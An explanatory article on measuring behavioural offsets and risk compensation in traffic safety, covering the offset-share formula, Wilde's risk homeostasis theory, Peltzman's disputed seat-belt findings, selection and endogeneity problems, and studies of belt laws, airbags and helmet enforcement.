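# Measuring whether safety measures lead people to take more risk

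## What a behavioural offset is and how its size is calculated

Studded winter tyres grip an icy road better than plain ones. A driver who fits them can keep to the old speed and skid less often, or take bends faster at about the same risk as before. In 1976 Rumar and colleagues measured the speeds of Swedish drivers on a curve without the drivers noticing. Those with studded tyres took the curve faster, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip, so they gained some speed and some safety. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans published by Science Serving Society, includes this study and compares the safety changes that engineering alone would predict with the changes that followed.

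A behavioural offset is the part of a safety measure's expected benefit that people lose by changing their behaviour in response to it, as the Swedish drivers did by going faster. Its size is judged against the measure's protective effect, the reduction in harm the measure would bring if nobody changed their behaviour.

Risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels, or is, better protected, is one of several causes of a behavioural offset. An offset can also arise without anyone feeling safer. In Israel, for example, engineers made green lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers of the coming change. Hakkert and Mahalel concluded in 1978 that crashes increased, and later work with film suggested that the blinking put drivers under extra pressure to decide, which could happen even if they felt no safer. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation"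 because it assumes an explanation for the effect it names. Road-safety researchers also use the term "behavioural adaptation" for every change of behaviour that a measure causes, including changes for the better (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

Moral hazard comes from insurance. A policyholder whose insurer will pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it, and the insurer cannot watch how carefully the policyholder drives. The difference from risk compensation lies in the kind of protection. Insurance makes an accident cheaper for the person who has it, but no less likely and no less injurious, so any loss of care is simply added harm. (Insured people may also claim more readily after an accident. Economists call that moral hazard too, but it changes the number of claims and not the number of crashes.)

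Risk homeostasis is the strongest of these claims. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people return to a preferred level of risk after every safety improvement, so that in the long run the offset is complete. Testing this requires calculating the size of the offset, which takes only simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic

Harm from an activity is the product of three quantities:

harm = exposure × accidents per unit of exposure × harm per accident

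Exposure is how much of the risky activity takes place, such as miles driven or tasks that people run on an AI system. Traffic researchers usually call the three factors exposure, risk and consequence, as in Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* and Nilsson's thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*.

Suppose people in a town drive 1,000 million kilometres a year, with one accident per million kilometres and one serious injury per ten accidents. That makes 100 serious injuries a year. A new restraint then cuts injuries per accident by 40% and changes nothing else, so 60 injuries would remain if everyone drove as before. But drivers can change the distance driven and the accident rate, by driving farther or less carefully. (Speed complicates this because faster crashes are also more severe, but the calculation is the same.) Suppose the town records 75 injuries with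 the new restraint.

Write e for the protective effect, here 40%, and r for the observed fall in harm, here 25%. The measure alone would have left a fraction 1 − e of the old harm, and the fraction that remains is 1 − r. Behaviour has therefore multiplied harm by

(1 − r) / (1 − e) = 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25

The offset share is the fraction of the protective effect that people lost by changing their behaviour:

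(e − r) / e = (40 − 25) / 40 = 37.5%

The multiplier of 1.25 could come from 25% more driving, from 25% more accidents per kilometre, or from a mixture such as 10% more driving with about 14% more accidents per kilometre. The injury total cannot separate these. With e fixed at 40%, other outcomes look like this:

| Observed fall in harm (r) | Injuries left out of 100 | Behaviour multiplies harm by | Offset share | Reading |
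|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55 | 0.92 | −0.125 | people take more care |
| 40% | 60 | 1.00 | 0 | no offset |
| 25% | 75 | 1.25 | 0.375 | partial offset |
| 0% | 100 | 1.67 | 1 | full offset |
| −10% | 110 | 1.83 | 1.25 | more than full: harm rises |

People would have to make their behaviour two-thirds more dangerous to cancel a 40% protective effect, ten times as dangerous to cancel a 90% effect, but only one-ninth more dangerous to cancel a 10% effect. The same change in behaviour can therefore slightly reduce the benefit of a strong measure but more than cancel the benefit of a weak one. For example, a multiplier of 1.25 applied to a measure with e = 10% gives an offset share of 2.25, and harm rises by an eighth.

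Evans uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change equals (1 + f) times the expected change, where f is the offset share with its sign reversed. In an experiment described in the Science Serving Society chapter, Evans and Herman had drivers wait at a crossing and judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. Sometimes the waiting car had its normal acceleration, and sometimes the experimenters restricted it. Normal acceleration would have added half a second of safety margin, but drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of that by accepting tighter gaps. This is an offset share of 74%, measured in seconds of margin rather than in crashes.

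### Wilde's claim that the offset is complete

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that how often accidents happen ultimately depends only on the population's "target level of risk". In this theory, people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept. If the road seems safer than they require, they speed up or drive more. Their combined actions produce the accident rate, which in turn affects how dangerous the road seems. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this process in detail to a thermostat. Better brakes change the accident rate only until drivers adjust, just as a warm day changes a room's temperature only until the heating adjusts. A lasting change requires changing the target level of risk, for instance by rewarding drivers who stay free of accidents.

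The claim concerns risk per hour on the road or per head of population, and the size of the offset depends on which unit is used. In Wilde's example, a new cigarette has half the death risk of the present kind, and smokers respond by smoking twice as much. Deaths per cigarette fall by half, which gives an offset share of 0, but deaths per smoker stay the same, which gives a share of 1. Across the population the share is above 1, because the safer cigarette also attracts new smokers and keeps existing ones from quitting. The theory then predicts that people will give up other unhealthy habits until the total death rate from lifestyle returns to its earlier level. This prediction is very hard to check, because a study would have to count every habit at once.

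Supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Casualties dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level as drivers found the new arrangement less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but weaker evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk, because we would expect a return to normal once any unfamiliar arrangement became familiar.

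The evidence against the theory is stronger. American road deaths per unit of distance were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from distance to hours could close that gap. Wilde replied that deaths per head had shown no such decline after allowing for periods of high unemployment, which defends the per-head version of the theory but doesn't answer Evans's objection to the per-hour version. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, reports Elvik's objection that the theory fits any result, because if accidents stay level, the target level of risk stayed the same, and if they fall, the target must have changed. As Vrolix notes, Wilde gave no way to measure the target independently, so nobody can rule out the second explanation. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, flatly rejected Wilde's statement that road-safety research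 had validated the theory.

Part of Wilde's mechanism may still hold. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on more than 4,500 encounters in Paris streets and a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants. People stood closer to someone in a mask. In the laboratory, participants came closer the more the mask lowered their sense of risk, and where it did not lower their sense of risk there was no credible effect on distance. Wilde would predict these results. But the researchers also put deliberately pessimistic values into a model of contagion, assuming that a mask only halves the risk and that people come 15 centimetres closer, and the mask's benefit still outweighed the harm from the lost distance. The model comes from *Behavioral risk compensation and the efficacy of nonpharmacological interventions* (Kacelnik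 and Kacelnik, 2022), which found plausible settings under which such measures range from highly beneficial to harmful. The model's curve linking distance to infection is an assumption. Even so, people can adjust towards their old level of risk without fully returning to it.

### Why an offset is not in itself a failure

In the town with the new restraint, people lost protection against 15 of the 40 injuries and kept it against the other 25, but they also gained something in return. Vrolix presents an economic model, due to Dulisse, in which a driver values both safety and other things, such as arriving sooner. A safety device adds safety without requiring the driver to give up anything else, and the driver then trades some of that safety for speed. The driver ends up safer than before the device, less safe than if they had not sped up, and more satisfied than if their speed had been held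 fixed.

The extra activity can even be the main benefit. Joergensen (2015) gives the example of gritting icy pavements. More elderly people dare to go out, and some of them will fall. Counting only broken bones will therefore understate the benefit of gritting.

This defence assumes that people know roughly what risk they are taking and that they weigh it. Evans doubted both. He found it hard to picture a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. The defence also assumes that the people who choose the risk are the ones who bear it, but a restraint inside the car does not protect pedestrians. If the multiplier of 1.25 came entirely from careless driving, pedestrian injuries might rise by a quarter while drivers' injuries fell by a quarter. The economist Sam Peltzman reported a shift of this kind, from drivers to pedestrians, among his 1975 findings on American car-safety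 rules.

### When an offset is likelier

James Hedlund reviewed the subject in a lecture that the journal *Injury Prevention* published in 2000. He proposed four conditions for compensation and thought it unlikely if any of them was missing.

People must notice a safety measure before they take more risk in response to it. They don't notice steel beams inside car doors, for example, and Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. The measure also has to affect them, by making the task physically easier or by changing how safe they feel. They need a reason to take more risk, such as saving time or enjoyment. They must also be free to take more risk, as most drivers are, because the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely.

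Elvik, whose list Vrolix also gives, added more specific predictions. One is that people will relax most where they had already been compensating for the hazard, so drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened. Figures from New South Wales fit this prediction. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, car speeds there were 3.2 km/h higher for every 30 centimetres of extra lane width. Another is that people will respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that reduce the harm they cause. Drivers notice better brakes every time they stop, but don't notice the benefit of a seat belt until they crash.

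On that reasoning, belts should have a small offset. Evans judged the share for compulsory belt-wearing to be between −0.2 and 0.1, which means drivers might, if anything, become more careful. Yet Vrolix lists thirteen studies that attribute the disappointing results of belts to offsetting behaviour. The conditions are useful rules of thumb about where to look for offsets, but they can't be used to calculate an offset's size or settle a dispute like this one.

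### The statistical ideas behind the numbers

Such disputes are usually about how a researcher estimated r. The observed fall in harm should be the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the measure, which is called the **counterfactual**. Last year's figure is often a poor estimate of it. If a recession would have reduced the town's 100 injuries to 90 anyway, then 75 injuries represent a fall of 17%, not 25%, and the offset share rises from 37.5% to 58%. The protective effect needs a different counterfactual, which is the harm that would have occurred with the measure if nobody had reacted to it.

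**Confounding** occurs when another factor is related to both the safety measure and the harm, which distorts the comparison. Herms counted 177 pedestrians hit over five years at 400 painted crossings, and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. That is nearly six times as many, but more people used the painted crossings, so the rate per user was about twice as high. Evans took this remaining difference as clear evidence that the paint had made crossing more dangerous, and suggested that the likely reason was a false sense of security among pedestrians. But some confounding remains if the people who chose the painted crossings differed in other ways that affected their risk, such as being older or slower.

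**Selection** is a common source of that trouble. People who chose the protection, or were chosen to receive it, differ from those who lack it. German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them. The brakes may have made drivers careless, or riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy them.

Any estimate from a limited number of cases is uncertain. A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Aranguren and colleagues report a similar range for their street study, where a mask brought people between 1 and 4 centimetres closer. The range excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the effect. Offset shares tend to have wide intervals because the subtraction and division used to calculate them turn a modest uncertainty in r into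 a large one. If the town's fall in injuries could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the offset share could be anywhere from 75% to zero.

That calculation still assumes that e is known. If the restraint's true protective effect were 30%, the same 25% fall would imply an offset share of 17%, and if it were 50%, the share would be one half. Researchers cannot estimate e from accident totals alone, because those totals already include the effects of any change in how people drive in response to the restraint.

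## Separating protection from changed behaviour in accident data

Accident records describe people who had the protection and may already have reacted to it. To separate the protective effect from the effect of changed behaviour, a researcher must either take an estimate of the protective effect from another source or find a count in the records that behaviour can affect but the device cannot. Sam Peltzman did both in his 1975 article on American car-safety rules, and people still dispute his results.

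### Treating the shortfall as changed behaviour

The residual method needs two predictions. One is the protective effect, e, which usually comes from crash tests or from comparing people who were in crashes. The other is the harm that would have occurred without the measure, which the researcher projects from earlier trends. Comparing this projection with the actual harm gives r. The method attributes the whole gap between e and r to changed behaviour.

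The American rules of the mid to late 1960s required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman took from engineering studies the prediction that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. For every 100 deaths with the devices, there would have been 120 without them, so e is 20/120, or about 17%. He based the other prediction on published death rates and their relation to economic and other variables. Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that Peltzman's research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without belts, compared it with the actual rate, and couldn't find any benefit.

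An r of zero gives an offset share of 1, and Peltzman concluded that the offsets were virtually complete. He stated most confidently that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) was more cautious about the cause, and described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

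Peltzman's offset included both changes in driving and the safety equipment that people would have bought without any rules. If that equipment would have provided half the benefit anyway, the rules had a protective effect of only about 9%. Drivers would then have cancelled that effect by becoming 10% more dangerous, rather than 20%.

When r is zero, the offset share is 1 whatever the value of e, so Peltzman's conclusion depends on the projected death rate. Suppose he projected 100 deaths without the rules and 100 occurred. If the right projection was 110, the rules cut deaths by 9% and the offset share is 0.45 instead of 1. If it was 120, there was no offset.

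Joksch (1976) criticised this step in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. He rebuilt the equations Peltzman had fitted to past years and found them unstable and therefore, in his view, useless for prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that he had left out important ones, and that the comparisons between places disagreed with the comparisons over time.

Other economists repeated the exercise and got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset in data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Because the results depend so much on the choice of data and variables, the leftover is a poor measure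 of how people drive.

### When the assumed protection is wrong

When a measure does reduce harm, an error in e also produces a false offset. In the town with the new restraint, using 40% for e when the true value is 30% raises the estimated offset share from about 17% to 37.5%.

Errors of that size do happen. In a 2024 talk, *Perspectives on highway safety*, Mannering lists successive estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of how much side airbags reduce deaths: 45% in 2004, 37% in 2006, 31% in 2008 and 25% in 2010. One reason he gives for the decline is that the safest drivers, who tend to have less severe crashes anyway, bought the new feature first. Anyone who used the 2004 figure as e and then observed a 25% fall in deaths would calculate an offset share of 44%, even if no driver had changed behaviour.

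Records of fatal crashes produce a different error. Levitt and Porter (2001), in *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness*, pointed out that a safety device affects whether a crash enters such records. If a driver alone in a car hits a tree and the belt saves them, the crash isn't in the file because nobody died. Every lone driver in the file who hit a tree died, belted or not, so the belt appears to have no effect.

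Two-car crashes contain more information, but the distortion remains. Suppose 100 unbelted and 100 belted drivers each collide with another car. The belt cuts a driver's chance of dying from 40% to 20%, and the other car's driver dies in 20% of the collisions either way.

| Crashes examined | Unbelted drivers killed | Belted drivers killed | Apparent effect of the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
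| Those with at least one death | 40 of 52 | 20 of 36 | 28% |
| Those in which the other driver died | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 50% |

The bottom row shows Levitt and Porter's correction, which keeps only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died. Such a crash is in the file whether or not the driver under study survives, so the driver's belt use no longer affects whether the crash is included. This leaves a smaller sample, and the comparison is still valid only if belted and unbelted drivers had equally severe crashes.

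This correction raised the estimated effectiveness of seat belts and lowered that of air bags, compared with earlier research. For a given fall in deaths, a residual calculation using the older figures would therefore underestimate the offset for belts and overestimate it for air bags.

Official counts of lives saved can miss an offset entirely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, starts from the deaths that occurred and uses its published effectiveness estimates to calculate how many people would have died without the devices. In the town, which had 75 injuries with a restraint that prevents 40%, this method gives 75/0.60 = 125 injuries without the restraint, and so 50 prevented. But the town had only 100 injuries before the restraint, so the real saving was 25. The other 25 would have happened only if people had driven in their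 new, riskier way without the restraint. More careless driving therefore increases the number of injuries the restraint appears to prevent.

### A gap that is only partly about behaviour

The value of e is still disputed. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, compared estimates of how much belts reduce deaths. Estimates from crash tests and crash records are mostly between 40% and 60%, while those from statewide death rates, including Cohen and Einav's and its later reassessment, are below 10%. Maheshri and Winston take this gap as a sign that crash-based methods are biased upwards, because they ignore changes in driving and leave out people who never crashed.

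They acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities but say that this can't explain the gap. It may explain a good deal of it. After a belt law, only some of the people who didn't wear belts start to. Suppose belt use rises from 20% to 40%, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%. Deaths among car occupants then fall from 91% to 82% of what they would be if nobody wore a belt, a drop of about 10%. If car occupants make up three-quarters of all road deaths, the total falls by about 7%. That is within the range of the statewide studies, even though nobody in the example drives any differently. Comparing the 7% directly with the 45% would give an offset share of 84%, when the true share is zero.

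Maheshri and Winston also point out that American belt use rose from roughly 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If belts cut risk by 45%, that rise should have reduced occupant deaths by about 14%. They concede that their comparison doesn't hold other influences constant, but find it difficult to name any that could explain the shortfall. Mannering suggests several, including heavier cars, distracting screens and a strong economy, since deaths per mile tend to rise in good times. Distraction may partly be a response to safer cars, but the residual method would attribute the whole shortfall to changed behaviour.

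### Counting the people whom the device cannot protect

A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so the number of pedestrians hit should rise if belts make drivers careless and stay the same if drivers carry on as before. Detecting a response this way requires a count of the pedestrians hit and a good estimate of what that count would have been without belts, but no estimate of e.

Turning the answer into an offset share does require e. If m is the factor by which behaviour multiplies harm, then

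offset share = (m − 1) × (1 − e) / e

In the town, if careless driving raised pedestrian injuries by a quarter, m would be 1.25 and the share would be 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 37.5%, as before. A 5% rise would give a share of 7.5%. The formula assumes that drivers become equally dangerous to themselves and to pedestrians. If they take their extra risks on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, those risks will not show up in the pedestrian count.

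Peltzman's data over time also implied that regulation had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been analysed separately. After Robertson modified the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and removed measures he considered distorting, the results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

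Who is counted matters because a group's deaths can rise for reasons unrelated to how car drivers behave. If more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers are as careful as ever, and a total that includes them will show a false offset. Counting the wrong people can also hide a real effect. Suppose belted drivers become 10% more dangerous to pedestrians, but half the pedestrians in the count were hit by buses and motorcycles, whose drivers gained no protection. The total then rises by only 5%. Researchers therefore need to know what hit each victim, and should not simply count everyone outside the car.

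Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, adjusting for vehicle type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per 100 million miles. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

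This is good evidence against a large offset, but the federal rules covered more than belts. They also included dual braking systems, which can protect pedestrians. Better brakes could have reduced collisions by, say, 8% while careless driving added 5%, and the total would still have fallen. The test works best for a device that protects only the people inside the car.

Small numbers make changes in deaths hard to detect. In a city that averages 20 pedestrian deaths a year, chance alone can move the annual count between roughly 11 and 29. A comparison of two periods needs about 3,000 deaths in each to distinguish a 5% rise from chance at the usual 95% level. A finding of no significant change in one city's pedestrian deaths is therefore weak evidence that the risk stayed the same.

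More data won't help if walking or traffic has changed for other reasons. By Mannering's figures, American pedestrian deaths have risen 80% from their low in 2009, and cyclist deaths 55% from their low in 2010. Cars gained many safety features over those years, and Mannering argues that such features expose other road users to faster or more distracted driving. But he notes that cars have also become heavier, and that many larger ones have vertical grilles, which can injure a pedestrian badly even at low speed. He also says deaths per kilometre have fallen in almost every other developed country. If safer cars were the main cause of the American rise, we would expect a similar rise in other rich countries where drivers have bought them. Researchers also need to measure how much people walk, because people who find a street frightening may stop walking there, which lowers the number of deaths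 just when drivers have become more dangerous.

### Counting accidents separately from injuries

A helmet or seat belt protects people once a crash has begun, so it should reduce injuries per accident without changing the number of accidents, unless people change how they ride or drive. One set of accident records can therefore be used to measure both protection and changed behaviour. Suppose a town had 1,000 accidents and 100 serious injuries before people began wearing helmets, and 1,250 accidents and 75 serious injuries afterwards. Serious injuries fell from 10 to 6 per 100 accidents, a protective effect of 40%, and the extra 250 accidents are the behavioural response.

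The method does not work for brakes or other devices that prevent accidents. It is also less reliable if people respond by going faster, because faster crashes are more severe. Some of the effect of the higher speeds then appears as more injuries per accident, which makes the device look less protective than it is. The accident count must also be complete. A rider who falls off in a helmet and gets up unhurt may never report it, so the helmet can reduce recorded accidents without preventing any.

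Motor racing avoids several of these problems. Every crash happens in front of officials and cameras, and the length of the race fixes the distance driven. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied new safety rules in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They found fewer serious injuries but more accidents per race, as quoted by Econlib, which is the pattern expected if riskier driving partly offsets the added protection. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) had also found that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly in response to safer cars.

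Racing drivers meet all four of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. They know their equipment, they feel the difference it makes, they have a lot to gain from overtaking, and the rules allow them to try it. A commuter gains perhaps a minute by driving harder and is constrained by the police and other traffic. The racing results show that skilled people can trade protection for speed when the reward is large, but they can't be used to estimate how much of that trade to expect on an ordinary road.

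Evidence from ordinary drivers is mixed. Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996) describes a study by the economist Steven Peterson and his colleagues, who found that drivers of cars with airbags had more accidents and caused more of them, enough to cancel the drivers' own safety gain. The same article says airbags reduce deaths in front-end collisions by 24% compared with belts alone. Cancelling that benefit would take about 32% more such collisions of the same severity, which is a big change in driving. But people chose their cars, and drivers who expected to crash may have been more likely to choose one with an airbag. Mannering believes that the safest drivers buy new safety features first, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. It is hard to say which bias was stronger without knowing how the same people drove before they had airbags.

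Uruguay made motorcycle helmets compulsory in 2007, but two of its nineteen departments, Soriano and Cerro Largo, refused to enforce the rule. After parliament passed a new law on misdemeanours in 2013, Soriano's governor relented and enforcement began that November. *Mandatory Helmet Use and the Severity of Motorcycle Accidents* (Carozzi, Cid and colleagues, 2021) compares the change in Soriano with that in the rest of the country.

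Helmet use among people in motorcycle accidents rose by about 90 percentage points. The chance that such an accident caused a serious or fatal injury fell by 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 11.3%, a drop of about 42%. Neither the number of accidents nor the mix of collisions and falls changed detectably. The number of traffic fines also stayed about the same, so a general crackdown on bad riding is unlikely to explain the fall in serious and fatal injuries.

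Carozzi and colleagues looked at how often people crashed as well as how badly they were hurt, which answers part of Maheshri and Winston's complaint about crash records. But their conclusion that riders did not respond is stronger than their estimates support. They estimated a change of 0.05 fewer people in motorcycle accidents per town per month, with a standard error of 0.625, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 fewer to 1.2 more. The average town nationwide had about four such people a month. If Soriano's towns were typical, the interval includes a rise of more than a quarter, which with a protective effect of 42% would mean an offset share of about 0.4. The best estimate is no offset, but the study cannot rule out one as large as the imaginary town's.

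The records also did not include how far people rode. Carozzi and colleagues mention earlier American research by Carpenter and Stehr, which found that laws requiring young people to wear bicycle helmets substantially reduced cycling. If some Uruguayans rode their motorcycles less because they disliked helmets, an unchanged number of accidents would mean more accidents per kilometre ridden.

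## When safety measures are adopted because harm is rising

The timing of helmet enforcement in Soriano seems to have depended more on national politics than on local accidents. But governments often adopt safety measures because harm has risen and voters want a response. Economists call this policy endogeneity: the adoption of a measure depends on the harm it is meant to affect, or on something that also drives that harm. Individuals also take precautions in response to danger. For example, a driver who seldom wears a seat belt may put it on in a snowstorm.

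### A rising trend and a chance spike

Suppose harm in a country grows by 10% a year. When it reaches 110, the government adopts a measure that cuts harm by 5%, and nobody changes their behaviour. The following year, harm is about 115 instead of the 121 it would have reached without the measure, but that is still a rise of 4.5% from 110. With e = 5% and r = −4.5%, the formula gives an offset share of 1.9, which would mean that riskier behaviour had cancelled the benefit almost twice over, even though the true share is zero.

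Chance can produce the opposite error. Suppose harm in a town averages 100 a year but jumps to 130 through bad luck, and the alarmed council adopts a measure that does nothing. Bad luck seldom lasts, so the best guess for the next year is 100, and the measure appears to have cut harm by 23%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can also hide a complete offset. If the measure had a protective effect of 10% and people cancelled all of it by taking more risk, harm would still drop from 130 to 100. The formula would then put the share cancelled at −1.3, as if people had become much more careful.

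If accidents happen independently, only about 2 in 1,000 towns that average 100 accidents a year will record 130 or more in a given year. But councils in those towns are the ones that act, so a study of towns that adopted the measure may include many of them.

Researchers can account for a temporary spike in harm by averaging several earlier years, and for steady growth by projecting the earlier trend, but they have to know which of the two happened. Suppose a town records harm of 100, 100 and then 130, adopts a safety measure, and then records 115. That is 15% above normal if the 130 was bad luck, but nearly 12% below the new normal if it was a lasting deterioration.

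Differences in cost can also bias the comparison. Rasmusen (1998), in *Observed Choice and Optimism in Estimating the Effects of Government Policies*, points out that governments use a policy more heavily where and when it costs less, so an analyst who treats all places as alike will overestimate the net benefit of extending it to the rest.

### Belt use and deaths in American states

Suppose unbelted car occupants would die at a rate of 10 per billion miles in one state and 20 in a second, where the roads are more dangerous. In the first state 20% of occupants wear belts, and in the second 60% do. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, the first state has 9.1 occupant deaths per billion miles and the second has 14.6. The state with more belt use has a 60% higher death rate, even though belts work equally well in both. It will probably have more pedestrian deaths too, because its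 roads are more dangerous for everyone. Counting deaths among people the device cannot protect therefore does not solve the problem of policy endogeneity.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, addressed this problem with data on the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's belt law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed within the period. Surveys of belt use, in which observers at selected junctions recorded whether people in front seats wore belts, covered 556 of the 765 combinations of state and year.

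Cohen and Einav estimated the elasticity of deaths to belt use, which is the percentage change in deaths per mile that goes with a 1% increase in belt use (for example, from 50% to 50.5%). They estimated it in three ways, each time adjusting for income, unemployment, speed limits and other influences, and for nationwide changes in each year.

| Comparison | Elasticity of occupant deaths | Elasticity of non-occupant deaths |
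|---|---|---|
| Without state effects | +0.114 | +0.158 |
| With state effects | −0.053 | −0.119 |
| With state effects and laws as instruments | −0.133 | −0.042 |

Taken at face value, the first row means belt use increases deaths among both the people who wear belts and pedestrians. Garbacz had found little or no offset in 1985, but later obtained positive figures of this kind from data on belt use and accepted that drivers were compensating. Cohen and Einav attribute such figures to the problem in the two-state example.

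The second row includes state effects, which account for permanent differences in danger between states, so it compares each state only with itself at other times. In this comparison, occupant deaths fall as belt use rises. But danger also changes within a state. If deaths climb and the state responds with a campaign to promote belts, belt use and deaths will rise together.

### Using laws as instruments

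The third row uses **instrumental variables**. An instrument is something that changes how much people use a protection but has no other connection with the harm. Cohen and Einav chose the belt laws. They first estimated how much each type of law raised belt use, and then related deaths to the belt use that the laws predicted. This leaves out people who buckled up because the roads had become worse. In the simplest case the method is a single division:

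effect of belt use on deaths = change in deaths due to the law / change in belt use due to the law

Some of the laws allowed only secondary enforcement, where police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. Others allowed primary enforcement, where police can stop the car for the belt alone. Secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and occupant deaths per mile fell by about 4%. Primary enforcement raised belt use by about 22 points, and deaths per mile fell by about 6%. For each extra point of belt use, deaths therefore fell by a little under 0.4% with secondary enforcement and a little under 0.3% with primary enforcement. These rates are reasonably close, as they should be if both types of law affect deaths by changing belt use.

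Policy endogeneity accounts for only part of the change from −0.053 to −0.133. Random errors in the surveys also pull the estimate towards zero, because a state that only appears to have more belted drivers won't have fewer deaths. Cohen and Einav checked this with a separate telephone survey and attributed about half of the change to such errors. The final figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to −0.04, which includes −0.053. The change of sign between the first two rows is better supported.

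### How large an offset the figures allow

When Cohen and Einav used instruments, their estimate for non-occupants was not significantly different from zero. The same was true when they looked only at pedestrians, and when they used counts of accidents from 17 states. They concluded there was no significant evidence of compensating behaviour.

The estimate of −0.042 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.28 to +0.20. Belt use averaged 31% just before a state's law and 48% just after. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, that rise would by itself cut deaths among car occupants by about 9%. At the upper end of the interval, the same rise would increase deaths outside the car by about 9%, an offset share of roughly 0.9. The best estimate is that drivers became slightly more careful, but the data are also consistent with an almost complete offset.

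The occupant figures imply something in between. An elasticity of −0.133 means that a rise from 31% to 48% cuts occupant deaths by 5.6%. If changed driving explained the whole gap between 5.6% and 9%, the offset share would be nearly 0.4. But the gap may have nothing to do with changed driving. Earlier studies found that more cautious people are likelier to obey belt laws, and cautious people crash less, so their belts save fewer lives. (Cohen and Einav looked for signs that later increases in belt use saved more lives than earlier ones, and found none.)

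*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with somewhat fewer observations and found an elasticity of −0.20. Adding data up to 2019 changed it to −0.23. These figures imply that deaths fell by 8.4% and 9.4%, which leaves little or no shortfall to attribute to changed driving.

One of Cohen and Einav's results does suggest compensation. When they compared deaths directly with the laws and measured proportional changes, non-occupant deaths per mile rose by about 9% in the states that started with primary enforcement. An increase that large would mean an offset share of about two-thirds. The rise disappeared when they used the death rate itself instead of its logarithm, and they attributed it to some other, unexplained influence. They then dropped primary laws as an instrument in the analysis of non-occupant deaths and used only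 secondary laws, but their conclusion did not change.

Anderson and colleagues found that the rise was no longer statistically significant once they included the later years. But when they weighted states by population, upgrading from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more non-occupant deaths in three out of four versions of the analysis. The increase was about 14% in the original period. They describe this as consistent with risk compensation, but the result depends heavily on California, which upgraded in 1993 and was by far the most populous of the six jurisdictions that did so by 1997.

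### Checking that people used the protection

Drivers can't respond to the protection of a belt they don't wear, so a researcher should check how much a measure changed use of the protection before looking for an offset. American belt laws varied widely in how much they changed belt use. The table is based on the belt use that Cohen and Einav recorded before and immediately after four states' laws, and again on the assumption that a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%.

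| State | Belt use before and after the law | Expected fall in occupant deaths if nobody drives differently | Rise in non-occupant deaths if the offset is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 33% to 73% | 21% | 27% |
| New York | 16% to 52% | 17% | 21% |
| Idaho | 24% to 27% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Maine | 50% to 50% | 0 | 0 |

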